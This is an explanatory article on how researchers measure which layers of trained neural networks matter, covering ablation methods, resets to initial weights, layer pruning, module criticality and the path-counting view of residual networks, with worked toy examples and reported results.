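# Which layers of a trained neural network matter most: evidence from resetting and removing layers

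## What does it mean to remove or reset a layer of a trained network?

A neural network is a function made of a sequence of simpler functions, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), combines them according to its weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over many examples until the network's final output is close to the desired one, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a text. Large networks have dozens of layers, and the training procedure doesn't fix in advance how much each one will contribute.

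To find out how much a trained network depends on one layer, researchers disable that layer and measure how far performance falls. This kind of test is called ablation. The results interest engineers because a model with fewer layers needs less memory and runs faster. Disabling a layer can mean skipping it, replacing its output with a fixed value, restoring its untrained weights or removing it permanently. These operations send different numbers into the rest of the network, so a layer that looks dispensable under one may look vital under another.

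### Plain networks, residual networks and transformers

In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input. A network with three layers f1, f2 and f3 computes f3(f2(f1(x))) for an input x, so the third layer receives only f2(f1(x)).

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, proposed a different arrangement, in which a layer's output is its input plus a change:

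y = x + f(x)

The path that carries x past the layer is called the residual connection, or skip connection. It was designed to make deep networks easier to train. On a large collection of labelled photographs, a plain network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18 (28.54 against 27.94 percent), although a deeper network can in principle match a shallower one if its extra layers pass their input on unchanged. With residual connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03 percent. Adding x to f(x) requires both to have the same length. Image networks change the length of their vectors at a few points, so the residual path must resize x there too, for instance with a learned linear map.

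The repeated unit of a residual network, often called a block, may contain several sets of weights. Researchers who remove layers usually treat the whole block as one layer.

Language models are residual networks too. Nearly all the large ones descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) described in *Attention Is All You Need*. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps one vector per token, which every layer updates. A layer does this with two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions in the text, as a weighted sum; in a model that predicts the next token, it can draw only on the current and earlier positions. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each sublayer has its own residual connection, so one layer makes two additions:

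a = x + attention(x)

y = a + feedforward(a)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vectors keep the same length throughout (512 numbers in the original model), so the output of any layer can serve as input to any other, which makes transformers easy to modify.

The two formulas leave out normalization, a step that rescales the vectors to keep them in a stable range. The original design, which *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) calls post-norm, normalizes after each addition, so even the part of the vector that skips the sublayer gets rescaled. Many later models normalize only the input to the sublayer, so x passes along the residual path unchanged.

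### The interventions

A toy network of three residual blocks illustrates the differences. The blocks multiply their inputs by 3, 1.1 and 2, respectively. Each block does this by adding a change to its input x, so the changes are 2x, 0.1x and x. An input of 1 becomes 3, then 3.3, then 6.6.

Bypassing a layer means passing its input straight to the next layer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did this to image classifiers by dropping f(x), so that y = x + f(x) became y = x. In the toy network, bypassing the first block gives 1 × 1.1 × 2 = 2.2, bypassing the second gives 6.0, and bypassing the third gives 3.3. One can also bypass a layer of a plain network, but only if its input and output are the same size, so for their comparison Veit and colleagues had to build a plain network with 128 channels in every layer.

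A second option is to leave the layer in place and overwrite its output, most obviously with zero. Setting the change that a residual block adds to zero has the same effect as bypassing the block, because x + 0 = x. In a plain network, however, zeroing a layer's output stops the input from affecting any later layer. Suppose the toy network had no residual connections and its layers simply multiplied by 3, 1.1 and 2. If the second layer's output is set to zero, the third layer computes 2 × 0 = 0, whether the original input was 1 or 1,000. Real layers usually also add constants to their weighted sums, so the final output may not be zero, but it will be the same for every input. A classifier in this state gives every picture the same label, however good its other layers are.

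Even on a residual branch, replacing a component's output with zero can disrupt later layers. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a component adds 100 to the vector regardless of the input. Later layers adapt to the 100 during training, so performance may collapse without it, even though it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the component's output with its average over a sample of inputs, so the next layer in this example still receives x plus 100.

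*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If the toy network's inputs are 1 and 3, the first block's changes are 2 and 6, with an average of 4. Replacing both changes with 4 gives final outputs of 11 and 15.4, compared with 6.6 and 19.8 for the intact network. The outputs still differ from each other because the residual path still carries the input. However, in the paper's preliminary tests on attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention sublayer), the mean variants often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the main experiments used zeros.

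Replacing a component's output with a constant can do damage both by removing information about the input and by feeding later layers a misleading or unfamiliar value. To separate these effects, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, searched for the constant that does the least harm and compared it with zero and the mean. They tested single attention heads and feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2-small, a small early language model, on sentences in which it must work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1 percent as much harm as zero and 33.0 percent as much as the mean. The best constant cannot do worse than the others by construction, so only the size of the difference is informative. None of these constants carries any information about the input, so most of the damage from zero ablation must have come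 from the replacement value. The ratio may well differ for whole layers of large models. But bypassing a residual layer is the same as replacing the change it makes with zero, so a large drop in performance after a bypass does not by itself prove that the layer computed something the rest of the network needed for that input.

The remaining tests change a layer's weights and require a record of the weights during training. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights, before training and after every epoch (one pass through the training examples). Checkpoint 0 holds the initial random weights, and the last checkpoint holds the trained weights.

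Re-initialization restores one layer of the trained model to its weights from checkpoint 0. All other layers keep their trained weights, and there is no further training. Re-randomization instead gives the layer new random weights, drawn from the same distribution as its initial ones. In a plain network, the next layer then receives the output of an untrained function. In a residual network, it receives the reset layer's input plus an arbitrary change. Suppose the first toy block's change was 0.3x before training. Re-initializing the block gives an output of 1.3 × 1.1 × 2 = 2.86. Re-randomizing it might give a change of −0.4x and an output of 0.6 × 1.1 × 2 = 1.32.

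If a network still performs well after a layer is re-initialized, it does not depend on what that layer learned, at least as long as the layer has its original starting weights, to which neighbouring layers may have adapted during training. If the network also performs well after the layer is re-randomized, it does not depend on those starting weights either. Zhang and colleagues found layers that withstand re-initialization but not re-randomization, and others whose reset reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

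Permanent deletion, or layer pruning, removes whole layers to make the model smaller. Right after pruning, the model gives the same outputs as one that bypasses those layers, because the next layer receives the same vector in both cases. But pruning usually removes several layers together, and it is often followed by healing, a short round of further training in which the remaining layers adapt to the loss. A score after healing measures what the remaining layers can learn to do without the missing ones, which may be much more than they could do right after pruning.

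### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions or images for which the model gives the right answer. It has a floor. Guessing among ten equally common labels gets 10 percent right, so a ten-way classifier at 10 percent has lost everything useful, and the floor for a test with four options is 25 percent. Researchers call this the chance level. A handful of benchmarks recur in studies of layer removal:

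- CIFAR10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.
- ImageNet, in the version that He and colleagues used, has 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 for validation. Chance is 0.1 percent.
- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options each.
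- HellaSwag asks for the right continuation of a short description out of four. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *HellaSwag*, measured human accuracy at 95.6 percent.
- BoolQ contains yes/no questions that people asked of their own accord, each to be answered from a passage of text. According to Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, a system that always gives the more common answer scores 62 percent, so a pruned model at 62 percent may have lost the ability altogether.
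- GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve.

For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer, so the model did not have to write anything. On GSM8K, a model normally has to write out a solution token by token, and an error in an early step can make all the later steps wrong.

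Accuracy also hides gradual damage. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9, and removing a layer lowers this to 0.4, with 0.2 for each of the three other options. The model's answer is still correct, but its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, increases. For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so here it rises from 0.11 to 0.92.

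For running text, researchers average the loss over all tokens and often report the exponential of that average, called perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four tokens each time. Some studies use perplexity even when a benchmark has answers to check. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) does so for GSM8K in its main comparisons, so the model doesn't have to solve any problem in full.

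The same paper gives a name to the most direct measure of a layer's importance. The necessity of a layer is the loss with the layer bypassed minus the loss of the full model:

necessity(layer) = loss(model with the layer bypassed) − loss(full model)

It depends on the task, because the loss does. A value near zero means that the model does about as well on that task without the layer, and a negative value means that it does better. (How much a layer's weights move when a model learns a new task is a separate quantity, which Abbes and colleagues call plasticity.)

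Suppose the correct output for the toy network is 6.6, and the loss is the distance between the network's output and 6.6. The full model then has a loss of zero, and we can calculate each layer's necessity from the output when that layer is bypassed.

| Bypassed block | Change it adds in the full network | Output without it | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (× 3) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Second (× 1.1) | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
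| Third (× 2) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The third block adds the largest change, but the first has the highest necessity because the later blocks multiply its contribution of 2 by 1.1 and then by 2. The size of a layer's change therefore does not reliably predict the effect of removing it. The losses from single bypasses also do not add up to the loss from a joint bypass. Bypassing the first and third blocks together reduces the output to 1.1, a loss of 5.5, while their separate losses sum to 7.7. In other networks the joint loss can be larger than the sum, so ranking layers by testing them one at a time does not show which group of layers a model can do without.

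## Which layers of a vision network can be reset to their untrained weights?

Zhang and colleagues found that resetting many layers of the image classifiers they tested to their random starting weights barely reduced accuracy, while resetting other layers reduced it to chance level. They called layers that withstand this re-initialization "ambient" in their February 2019 preprint and "robust" in the 2022 journal version. In both, they called layers that don't withstand it "critical".

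The researchers trained each network for 100 epochs. They then reset each layer to checkpoint 0 and, in separate tests, to later checkpoints. The resulting test errors show how much training each layer needed before its weights worked in the finished network. A layer that works with its weights from checkpoint 0 needed no training. The preprint sets no numerical limit for what counts as almost no increase in test error. Zhang and colleagues argued that the contrast between robust and critical layers was so sharp that they didn't need one.

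### Fully connected networks and VGG

The simplest network tested was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer below. It had three layers of 256 units and a final layer that assigned a label, and it learned to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, an easy and widely used collection of small grey images. Re-initializing the first layer severely reduced accuracy, but re-initializing any other layer made hardly any difference. Re-randomizing any one layer, which gives it freshly drawn weights, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

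So the upper layers of this network can work without training, but only with the specific random weights that the rest of the network has adapted to. Random weights scramble a layer's input, but a wide enough layer preserves most of the information in it.

Zhang and colleagues interpreted the result in terms of capacity, which is roughly how complicated a function a network can represent. A network with more capacity than its task requires can do its learning in the bottom layer, nearest the input, and leave the layers above as random transformations. If that is right, upper layers should matter less in wider networks. The average rise in error from re-initializing an upper layer did shrink as the researchers added units to each layer. Harder tasks should also require learning in more layers. CIFAR10 has as many classes as MNIST and a similar number of training images, but its photographs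 are harder to classify. Adding units did less to reduce the rise in error on CIFAR10 than on MNIST.

This explains why some layers can stay random, but not why the first layer in particular has to learn. One possible explanation is that training computes its updates from the output backwards, and the updates may grow on the way, so earlier layers change more. Zhang and colleagues doubted this because the transition from layer to layer should then be gradual, and they found a sharp break after the first layer. The first layer's position probably matters too, because no later layer of a plain network can recover information about the pixels that the first layer discards.

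VGG networks are also plain networks, but most of their layers are convolutional. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces its own map, called a channel. The VGG networks on CIFAR10 had more critical layers than the fully connected network on MNIST, but the critical layers were still the lower ones, and the upper layers were robust.

### Residual networks

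In residual networks, or ResNets, the critical layers are spread over the whole depth, and the reason seems to lie in the residual path. A ResNet begins with an ordinary convolutional layer, continues with several stages of residual blocks (usually four), and ends with a linear layer that assigns the label. From one stage to the next, the height and width of the image halve and the number of channels doubles. Only the first block of each stage therefore needs a learned map W on its residual path:

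later blocks of a stage: y = x + f(x)

first block of a stage: y = Wx + f(x)

Resetting a later block in a stage makes its f an untrained function, but x still passes through. Resetting the first block also replaces W with random weights, so no trained route past the block remains. Zhang and colleagues suggested thinking of each stage as a small network that, like a VGG network, is sensitive to resets in its early layers and robust to them in its later ones.

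Every residual block that withstood re-initialization also withstood re-randomization, which fits Veit and colleagues' finding that many residual blocks can be deleted. The final linear layer withstood only re-initialization. The unchanged path probably also explains this difference, because the final linear layer doesn't have one.

The smaller networks tolerated resetting less well after training on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than after training on CIFAR10. In ResNet18, many blocks whose skip connection passes the input through unchanged were robust to resetting after training on CIFAR10 but sensitive to it after training on ImageNet. A network may therefore still depend on what a block has learned even when the input can bypass that block.

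### Resetting, freezing and leaving out

A robust block might be useless, or it might do something useful with its random weights. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues trained further networks in which these blocks never learned anything. In one version they froze the blocks, keeping them at their random starting weights while everything else trained. In another they built the network without the blocks and trained what was left. The preprint gives the following test error rates, in percent:

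| Network | Data | Full network | One block reset (mean ± standard deviation) | Blocks frozen | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR10 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet101 | CIFAR10 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR10 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
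| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

All the interventions concern the residual blocks other than the first in each stage (12 of 16 in ResNet50). The reset column is an average over separate tests, each of which disables one block of a trained network, whereas the two columns to its right are for networks whose other layers were trained with all of these blocks disabled. The "left out" figure is the same for all three networks because they differ only in how many blocks each stage has, so removing the extra blocks leaves the same small network.

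On CIFAR10, that small network's error rate is less than one percentage point higher than that of the full networks. The extra blocks improve accuracy only slightly, so it's no surprise that resetting one of them does little harm.

On ImageNet, the extra blocks of ResNet152 contribute a lot together, even though resetting just one does little harm on average. Leaving them all out raises the error by almost 10 points, from 31.74 to 41.50 percent, while the average increase from resetting a single one is only 0.68 points.

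On ImageNet, ResNet101 and ResNet152 with frozen random blocks beat the smaller networks without them by more than 5 points. In ResNet50, however, leaving the blocks out lowers the error from 44.36 to 41.50 percent. Random blocks therefore seem to help the two deeper networks and hurt ResNet50. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the blocks are needed to maintain accuracy on ImageNet because leaving them out does so much worse, but this general statement in their preprint leaves out the ResNet50 exception.

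### Resetting several layers together

Unlike the frozen networks, which could adapt to their random blocks, a finished network has no chance to adapt when several trained layers are reset at once, and it usually fails even if it can tolerate resetting each of them alone. Zhang and colleagues showed this first with a fully connected network trained on MNIST, which had five layers of 256 units. Every layer above the first was robust when reset alone, but resetting all of them together ruined the network. Resetting two out of every three layers worked slightly better. Resetting every other layer preserved the network's performance, with about half of its layers at their starting weights.

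Residual networks on CIFAR10 behaved similarly. ResNet18 still performed fairly well after all blocks except the first of each stage were reset, but the deeper networks did not. ResNet50 did slightly better when the reset was limited to the first and last stages, and better still when alternate blocks were reset. In ResNet152, too, about half of the layers could be reset together if they were well chosen. Alternating may help because a trained layer can compensate for a slightly wrong input before more errors accumulate, but the experiments do not test this.

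Joint resets matter for one of the study's theoretical aims, which was to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still generalize, meaning that they do well on examples they have not seen. A classical type of bound limits the error on new examples to the training error plus a penalty B(m, n), which grows with the number of weights m and shrinks with the number of training examples n. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the weights can return to their random starting values, which owe nothing to the training data, and that this raises the training error by at most ε. For the network after the reset, the bound then becomes

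error on new examples ≤ training error + ε + B((1 − ρ)m, n)

The penalty now counts only the weights that still depend on the data. But ρ has to refer to layers that can be reset together, so it can't be found by adding up all the layers that are robust individually. The bound also requires guessing, before seeing the data, which layers these will be. Zhang and colleagues thought this was feasible because the position of the robust layers followed from the architecture in most of their experiments. They also acknowledged that, for large networks, bounds based on counting weights are normally too loose to be informative.

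### How the training method changes the pattern

Those experiments mostly trained networks without batch normalization or weight decay, which is unusual. Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread over the current batch of images, and weight decay pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every update. Zhang and colleagues left both out because they wanted to study how layers change in response to the task, with as few other influences on the weights as possible. Adding both lowers ResNet50's error from 8.4 to 5.0 percent on CIFAR10 and from 34.8 to 25.0 percent on ImageNet.

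In the networks that had batch normalization and weight decay, the division into robust and critical layers was still easy to see. However, resetting many layers of ResNet50 to their weights from checkpoint 1, after a full epoch of training, did more harm than resetting them to their random weights from checkpoint 0. Zhang and colleagues suspected that early training changes some layers drastically and that later training partly reverses this. The CIFAR10 results supported this explanation, because the weights of these layers were farther from their starting values after one epoch than at the end of training. On ImageNet, the link between this distance and the harm from resetting was not clear.

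In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024), Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues ran a larger test on fifty models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and practically the same ImageNet training images but were trained with different methods. They gave one layer at a time new random weights, leaving batch normalization unchanged, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible labels before and after. Their criticality score is the cosine distance between these two lists of probabilities, averaged over 10,000 images and three random draws. It ranges from 0 percent, when the predictions do not change, to 100 percent, when they change completely. Unlike accuracy, the score also reflects cases where a model replaces one wrong answer with another.

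No layer had a score near zero in all fifty models. For example, one convolution in the last block of the third stage averaged 36 percent but scored 95 percent in a model trained with PixMix, which alters the training images. Only a few layers were critical regardless of training, including the network's first convolution and the final classification layer. The layers that convert the image to a new shape at the start of a stage were also often critical, as in the 2019 results, though in the deeper stages this depended on the training method.

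Some of the differences between methods were systematic:

- Adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it, raised the average criticality, and stronger alterations raised it further. The increase was mainly in the first two stages.
- Three methods of self-supervised learning, in which the model learns from images without labels before it learns to classify, produced many dispensable layers in the last three stages. SimCLRv2, a fourth such method, produced none.
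- Modern training recipes, which combine many refinements and often train for longer, made early layers more critical and deeper layers less so.

These results weaken the idea that the architecture alone can be used to predict which layers are robust. They do not directly contradict the 2019 experiments, because Gavrikov and colleagues reset single convolutions while Zhang and colleagues reset whole residual blocks, and because fresh random weights are a harsher test than a layer's own starting weights. Most layers in the fifty models also scored between the extremes, so the sharp contrast in the 2019 study looks more like a feature of the networks and measure it used.

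### What distinguishes a critical layer

How much training changes a layer is only sometimes related to whether the layer is critical. According to the abstract of the journal version by Zhang and colleagues, robust layers in many cases hardly change during training, but the measurements in the preprint are mixed. In the fully connected network on MNIST, neither the typical change in a layer's weights nor the largest single change matched the layer's robustness. In VGG16, the typical change roughly matched, but the largest change was high in some upper layers that were perfectly robust. In ResNet50, critical layers had changed slightly more than robust ones, but batch normalization and weight decay blurred this weak relation.

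Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, reset individual modules of ResNet18, where a module is a single linear operation such as one convolution. Judged by training error, one convolution in the second stage stood out as critical, while most of the other modules could be reset to their starting weights with little effect. The pattern was similar with a different way of choosing the starting weights and with a different training algorithm. Distance from initialization did not separate critical modules from the rest, and neither did the spectrum of the weights, which describes how strongly a layer stretches or shrinks its input in different directions.

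A distance tells us how far a module's weights are from where they started, but nothing about how the network would perform with weights that lie in between. Chatterji and colleagues therefore measured what happens on the way back. Call the module's starting weights θ0 and its trained weights θF. The points on the straight line between them are

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ0 + α θF

so α = 1 gives the trained weights and α = 0 a complete reset. At each point they also add random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights, while all other modules keep their trained values. The module criticality is

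μ = the smallest possible value of α² ‖θF − θ0‖² / σ²

where α and σ lie between 0 and 1 and the average training error must not exceed a limit ε. The expression ‖θF − θ0‖ stands for the distance between the starting and trained weights. A module has low criticality if it can go most of the way back (small α) and tolerates a lot of noise when it gets there (large σ). One can picture the loss as a landscape with a valley that connects the trained weights to the starting weights. For a module that the network can easily spare, the valley is wide and stays low. For a critical module, it becomes narrow or starts to climb.

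Two modules can move equally far from initialization during training and still differ greatly in criticality. Suppose both have moved a distance of 10. The first can be returned to α = 0.1 and withstands noise of 0.05 there, so its criticality is 0.01 × 100 / 0.0025 = 400. The second can be returned only to α = 0.8 and withstands noise of 0.02 there, so its criticality is 0.64 × 100 / 0.0004 = 160,000.

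The criticality of a whole network is the sum over its modules. It is meant to predict generalization, and the reasoning goes as follows. If every module can get close to its starting weights, which owe nothing to the training data, then training has selected the network from a small set of possibilities, and a network from a small set has less opportunity to fit accidents of the training examples. Chatterji and colleagues made this precise with PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error on new examples by how far the training data has moved a distribution over weights away from one fixed in advance. With m training examples, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, their bound is

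error on new examples ≤ ε + √( (μ/4 + log(m/δ) + smaller terms) / (m − 1) )

Here μ is a joint version of network criticality, in which all modules move back and receive noise at the same time. The result also depends on the assumption that moving the weights back and adding noise never improves the error on new examples. They consider this assumption realistic but do not prove it.

The bound is too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee for these networks. In the main comparison on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images, the lowest network criticality was 170,000, for ResNet34. The error limit was 0.1. If we insert the summed criticality and ignore the other terms, the right-hand side is already 0.1 + √(42,500/49,999), or about 1.02, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The more practical question is whether networks with lower criticality generalize better.

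Chatterji and colleagues ranked nine networks by criticality and by generalization error, the difference between test and training error. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.55 on CIFAR10, where 1 means they agree on every pair of networks and −1 means they disagree on every pair. The best of the older measures they tried reached 0.42. On CIFAR100, a version with 100 classes, the values were 0.55 and 0.33. Criticality also correctly predicted that a ResNet18 trained on true labels would generalize better than one trained on data with 20 percent of the labels wrong.

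A τ of 0.55 means that the rankings agreed on 28 of the 36 pairs of networks. Much of this agreement comes from pairs that are easy to rank. On CIFAR10, 14 of the pairs compare a fully connected network, with a generalization error above 26 percent, to a convolutional one with an error below 9 percent, and criticality ranked all of them correctly. Among the seven convolutional networks alone, it ranked 14 pairs correctly and 7 incorrectly, a τ of 0.33.

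Criticality did worse at comparing networks of different widths. The researchers trained four versions of ResNet18 that differed only in number of channels. On CIFAR10, the widest had the lowest generalization error, 2.88 percent against 6.27 for the narrowest, but also the highest criticality. Criticality ranked the four networks in exactly the wrong order, with a τ of −1, and the older measures did no better. The 2019 study had found more robust upper layers in wider fully connected networks, which might have suggested that wider networks would have lower criticality. The sum evidently doesn't capture why width helps.

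Using their own criticality score, Gavrikov and colleagues found only a weak relation between criticality and accuracy in their fifty models. The rank correlation was −0.46 overall and −0.17 without the adversarially trained models, which have high criticality and low accuracy. The negative sign agrees with the theory of Chatterji and colleagues, in which lower criticality is better, although Gavrikov and colleagues describe that theory as predicting the reverse. Because the correlation was so weak, they thought criticality was unlikely to have a causal effect on accuracy.

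### Uses of the test

Robust blocks offer a simple way to make a network unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues stored four sets of random weights for every block and swapped some of them in each time the network classified an image. In a small ResNet with two stages, replacing one block per stage lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 images from 91.05 to 87.70 percent, but raised it from 12.75 to 71.18 percent on images that a simple attack had altered to make the network misclassify them. Against a stronger attack, accuracy rose only from 0.33 to 9.65 percent, and the researchers expected that an attacker who accounted for the randomness might defeat the method completely.

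Resets can also help explain transfer learning, in which a network trains on a large dataset and then adapts to a smaller one (fine-tuning). In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. Using an extended version of module criticality, they found narrower valleys in the upper modules, meaning that the weights there could move less before performance dropped. In VGG networks, by contrast, the upper layers were the robust ones. The pattern may differ here because a fine-tuned network starts from weights that already contain useful filters, and the lower layers can probably keep most of theirs. Fine-tuning also changed the outputs of the upper layers more. On the X-rays, the similarity between a layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning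 fell from 0.62 in the first convolution to 0.05 in the last stage, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling.

Other researchers retrain the layer after resetting it, which shows whether the missing weights can be recovered but not whether the network needed them. *Scaling shared model governance* (2018), which predates the Zhang preprint by about two months, uses this method to measure how much training it takes to restore a model when one layer is missing. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) retrains layers on images altered to deceive the network. Retraining only the late layers does not protect the network against such images, which suggests that at least part of the weakness lies in earlier layers.

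Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) combined resets with and without retraining in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* to find out where networks store memorized examples. Earlier work had pointed to the last few layers. The team gave 10 percent of the training images a random wrong label. Nothing in such an image suggests the wrong label, so a network that reproduces it must have memorized it. They then trained two residual networks and a small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, and rewound parts of each network to earlier checkpoints. In the transformer, they rewound one whole layer at a time.

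The networks learned most of the wrong labels late, and their accuracy on the mislabelled images stayed below 20 percent until the 30th epoch. If a particular layer held the memorized labels, rewinding it to an earlier epoch should erase them. Rewinding generally did not erase them, even in the final layers. When rewinding a layer did lower accuracy on the mislabelled images, it usually lowered accuracy on correctly labelled images too, and the depth of these critical layers differed between the three architectures. The results were the same for correctly labelled images so unusual that the network had to memorize them.

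Rewinding alone can mislead here, because layers may learn at different speeds. So Maini and colleagues also reset the layers of a small ResNet to their starting weights, one layer at a time, and retrained each on correctly labelled images only, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels with nearly 100 percent accuracy. The retrained layer had never received those labels, so the other layers must already have contained the information.

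If the network recovers the wrong labels after retraining, the layer was redundant for memorizing them. Failure to recover them doesn't show that the layer was needed, because retraining may have found a different solution. For one layer of a network trained on MNIST, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70 percent during retraining but ended below 10 percent.

The results were clearer for individual units than for layers. On average, switching off about 5 units or channels was enough to change the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. These units were scattered over many layers.

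## Why can a network survive the loss of a whole layer?

Some layers are dispensable because they do little, and many deep layers of language models make only small changes to the vectors they receive. But networks can also survive the loss of layers that contribute a lot. This is partly because of residual connections. Some training methods also prepare a network for missing layers, and in language models, later layers often compensate for much of what is lost.

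### Many paths through one network

To see what difference residual connections make, Veit and colleagues deleted layers from two image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, one at a time and without further training. Deleting any layer from the first, a plain 15-layer VGG network, reduced it to chance, an error rate of about 90 percent. The second was a 110-layer ResNet, grouped into 54 residual blocks, which had an error rate of 6.10 percent when intact. Deleting a block made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the blocks that shrink the image at the start of a new stage, and even then the damage was modest. A 200-layer ResNet gave similar results on ImageNet, although deleting the shrinking blocks did more damage there.

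Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by counting the paths from input to output. At every residual block, the signal can go through the function f or around it, along the residual connection. Each block therefore doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Deleting a block removes only the paths that go through its f, which leaves half of them, or 2^(n−1). A plain network has only one path, which runs through every layer, so deleting any layer breaks it.

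In the toy network from earlier, the three blocks add 2, 0.1 and 1 times their input, and each of the eight paths appears as a separate term:

(1 + 2)(1 + 0.1)(1 + 1) = 1 + 2 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 6.6

The first term is the path that skips every block, and the last is the path through all three. Bypassing the first block removes the four terms that contain its factor of 2, which add up to 4.4, while bypassing the second removes four terms that add up to only 0.6. So path counting explains why deleting a block doesn't disconnect a residual network, but it doesn't show which blocks matter, because every block lies on the same number of paths. The blocks of a real network are also nonlinear, so its output doesn't split into separate terms like this.

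### Short paths and multiple deletions

The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of paths have a length between 19 and 35. To find out which lengths matter for training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that travels backwards from the output and is used to compute training updates. They sent it along one randomly chosen path at a time and found that its size fell roughly exponentially with path length. They then multiplied the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length, and concluded that almost all of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of all paths.

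As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that it learned mostly from short paths. Its error rate was 5.96 percent, not a statistically significant difference from the fully trained network's 6.10 percent.

Deletions mainly destroy long paths, because a path that goes through many blocks is more likely to include a deleted one. After d deletions from n blocks, the share of paths of length x that survive is

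C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. One deletion from 54 blocks leaves 81 percent of the paths of length 10 but only 26 percent of those of length 40. Ten deletions leave 34 percent of the paths of length 5, 10 percent of those of length 10 and 1.5 percent of those of length 17.

The error rate rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks at random. They describe the damage from up to ten deletions as slight, but with ten deleted the error rate was around 20 percent, more than three times its original level. Deleting twenty severely reduced performance. Residual connections therefore make a network robust to losing one block or a few, but not many, which fits the earlier finding that resetting many layers of a vision network together usually ruins it.

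### Is a residual network an ensemble?

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Its performance declines gradually as models are removed, and Veit and colleagues argued that residual networks behave similarly. They acknowledged that residual networks are not strict ensembles. The 2^54 paths share only 54 sets of block weights, which are trained together.

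*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers further but rather indirect support for the ensemble reading. It tests networks with several residual functions side by side in each block. One with 14 layers and ten functions per block had an error rate of 6.42 percent on CIFAR10, close to the 6.61 and 6.37 percent of two 110-layer ResNets with the same number of weights. An 8-layer version with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37 percent. The results show that width can replace depth on this task, but not that the paths of a deep network work independently.

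The ensemble reading also doesn't explain why the block after a removed one still works, even though it receives an input it never received in training. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), who raised this question in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose that the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the others refine it, rather than each computing something new. If one block is removed, the next receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which it can still improve.

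In their formal version, every block's value for a feature should equal the feature's final value on average:

average of (value after block k − final value) = 0

The change each block adds must therefore average zero. Greff and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a 50-layer ResNet. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low on average. An average near zero is weak evidence, since batch normalization makes it likely anyway. The shrinking spread is what we would expect if the blocks were refining an estimate.

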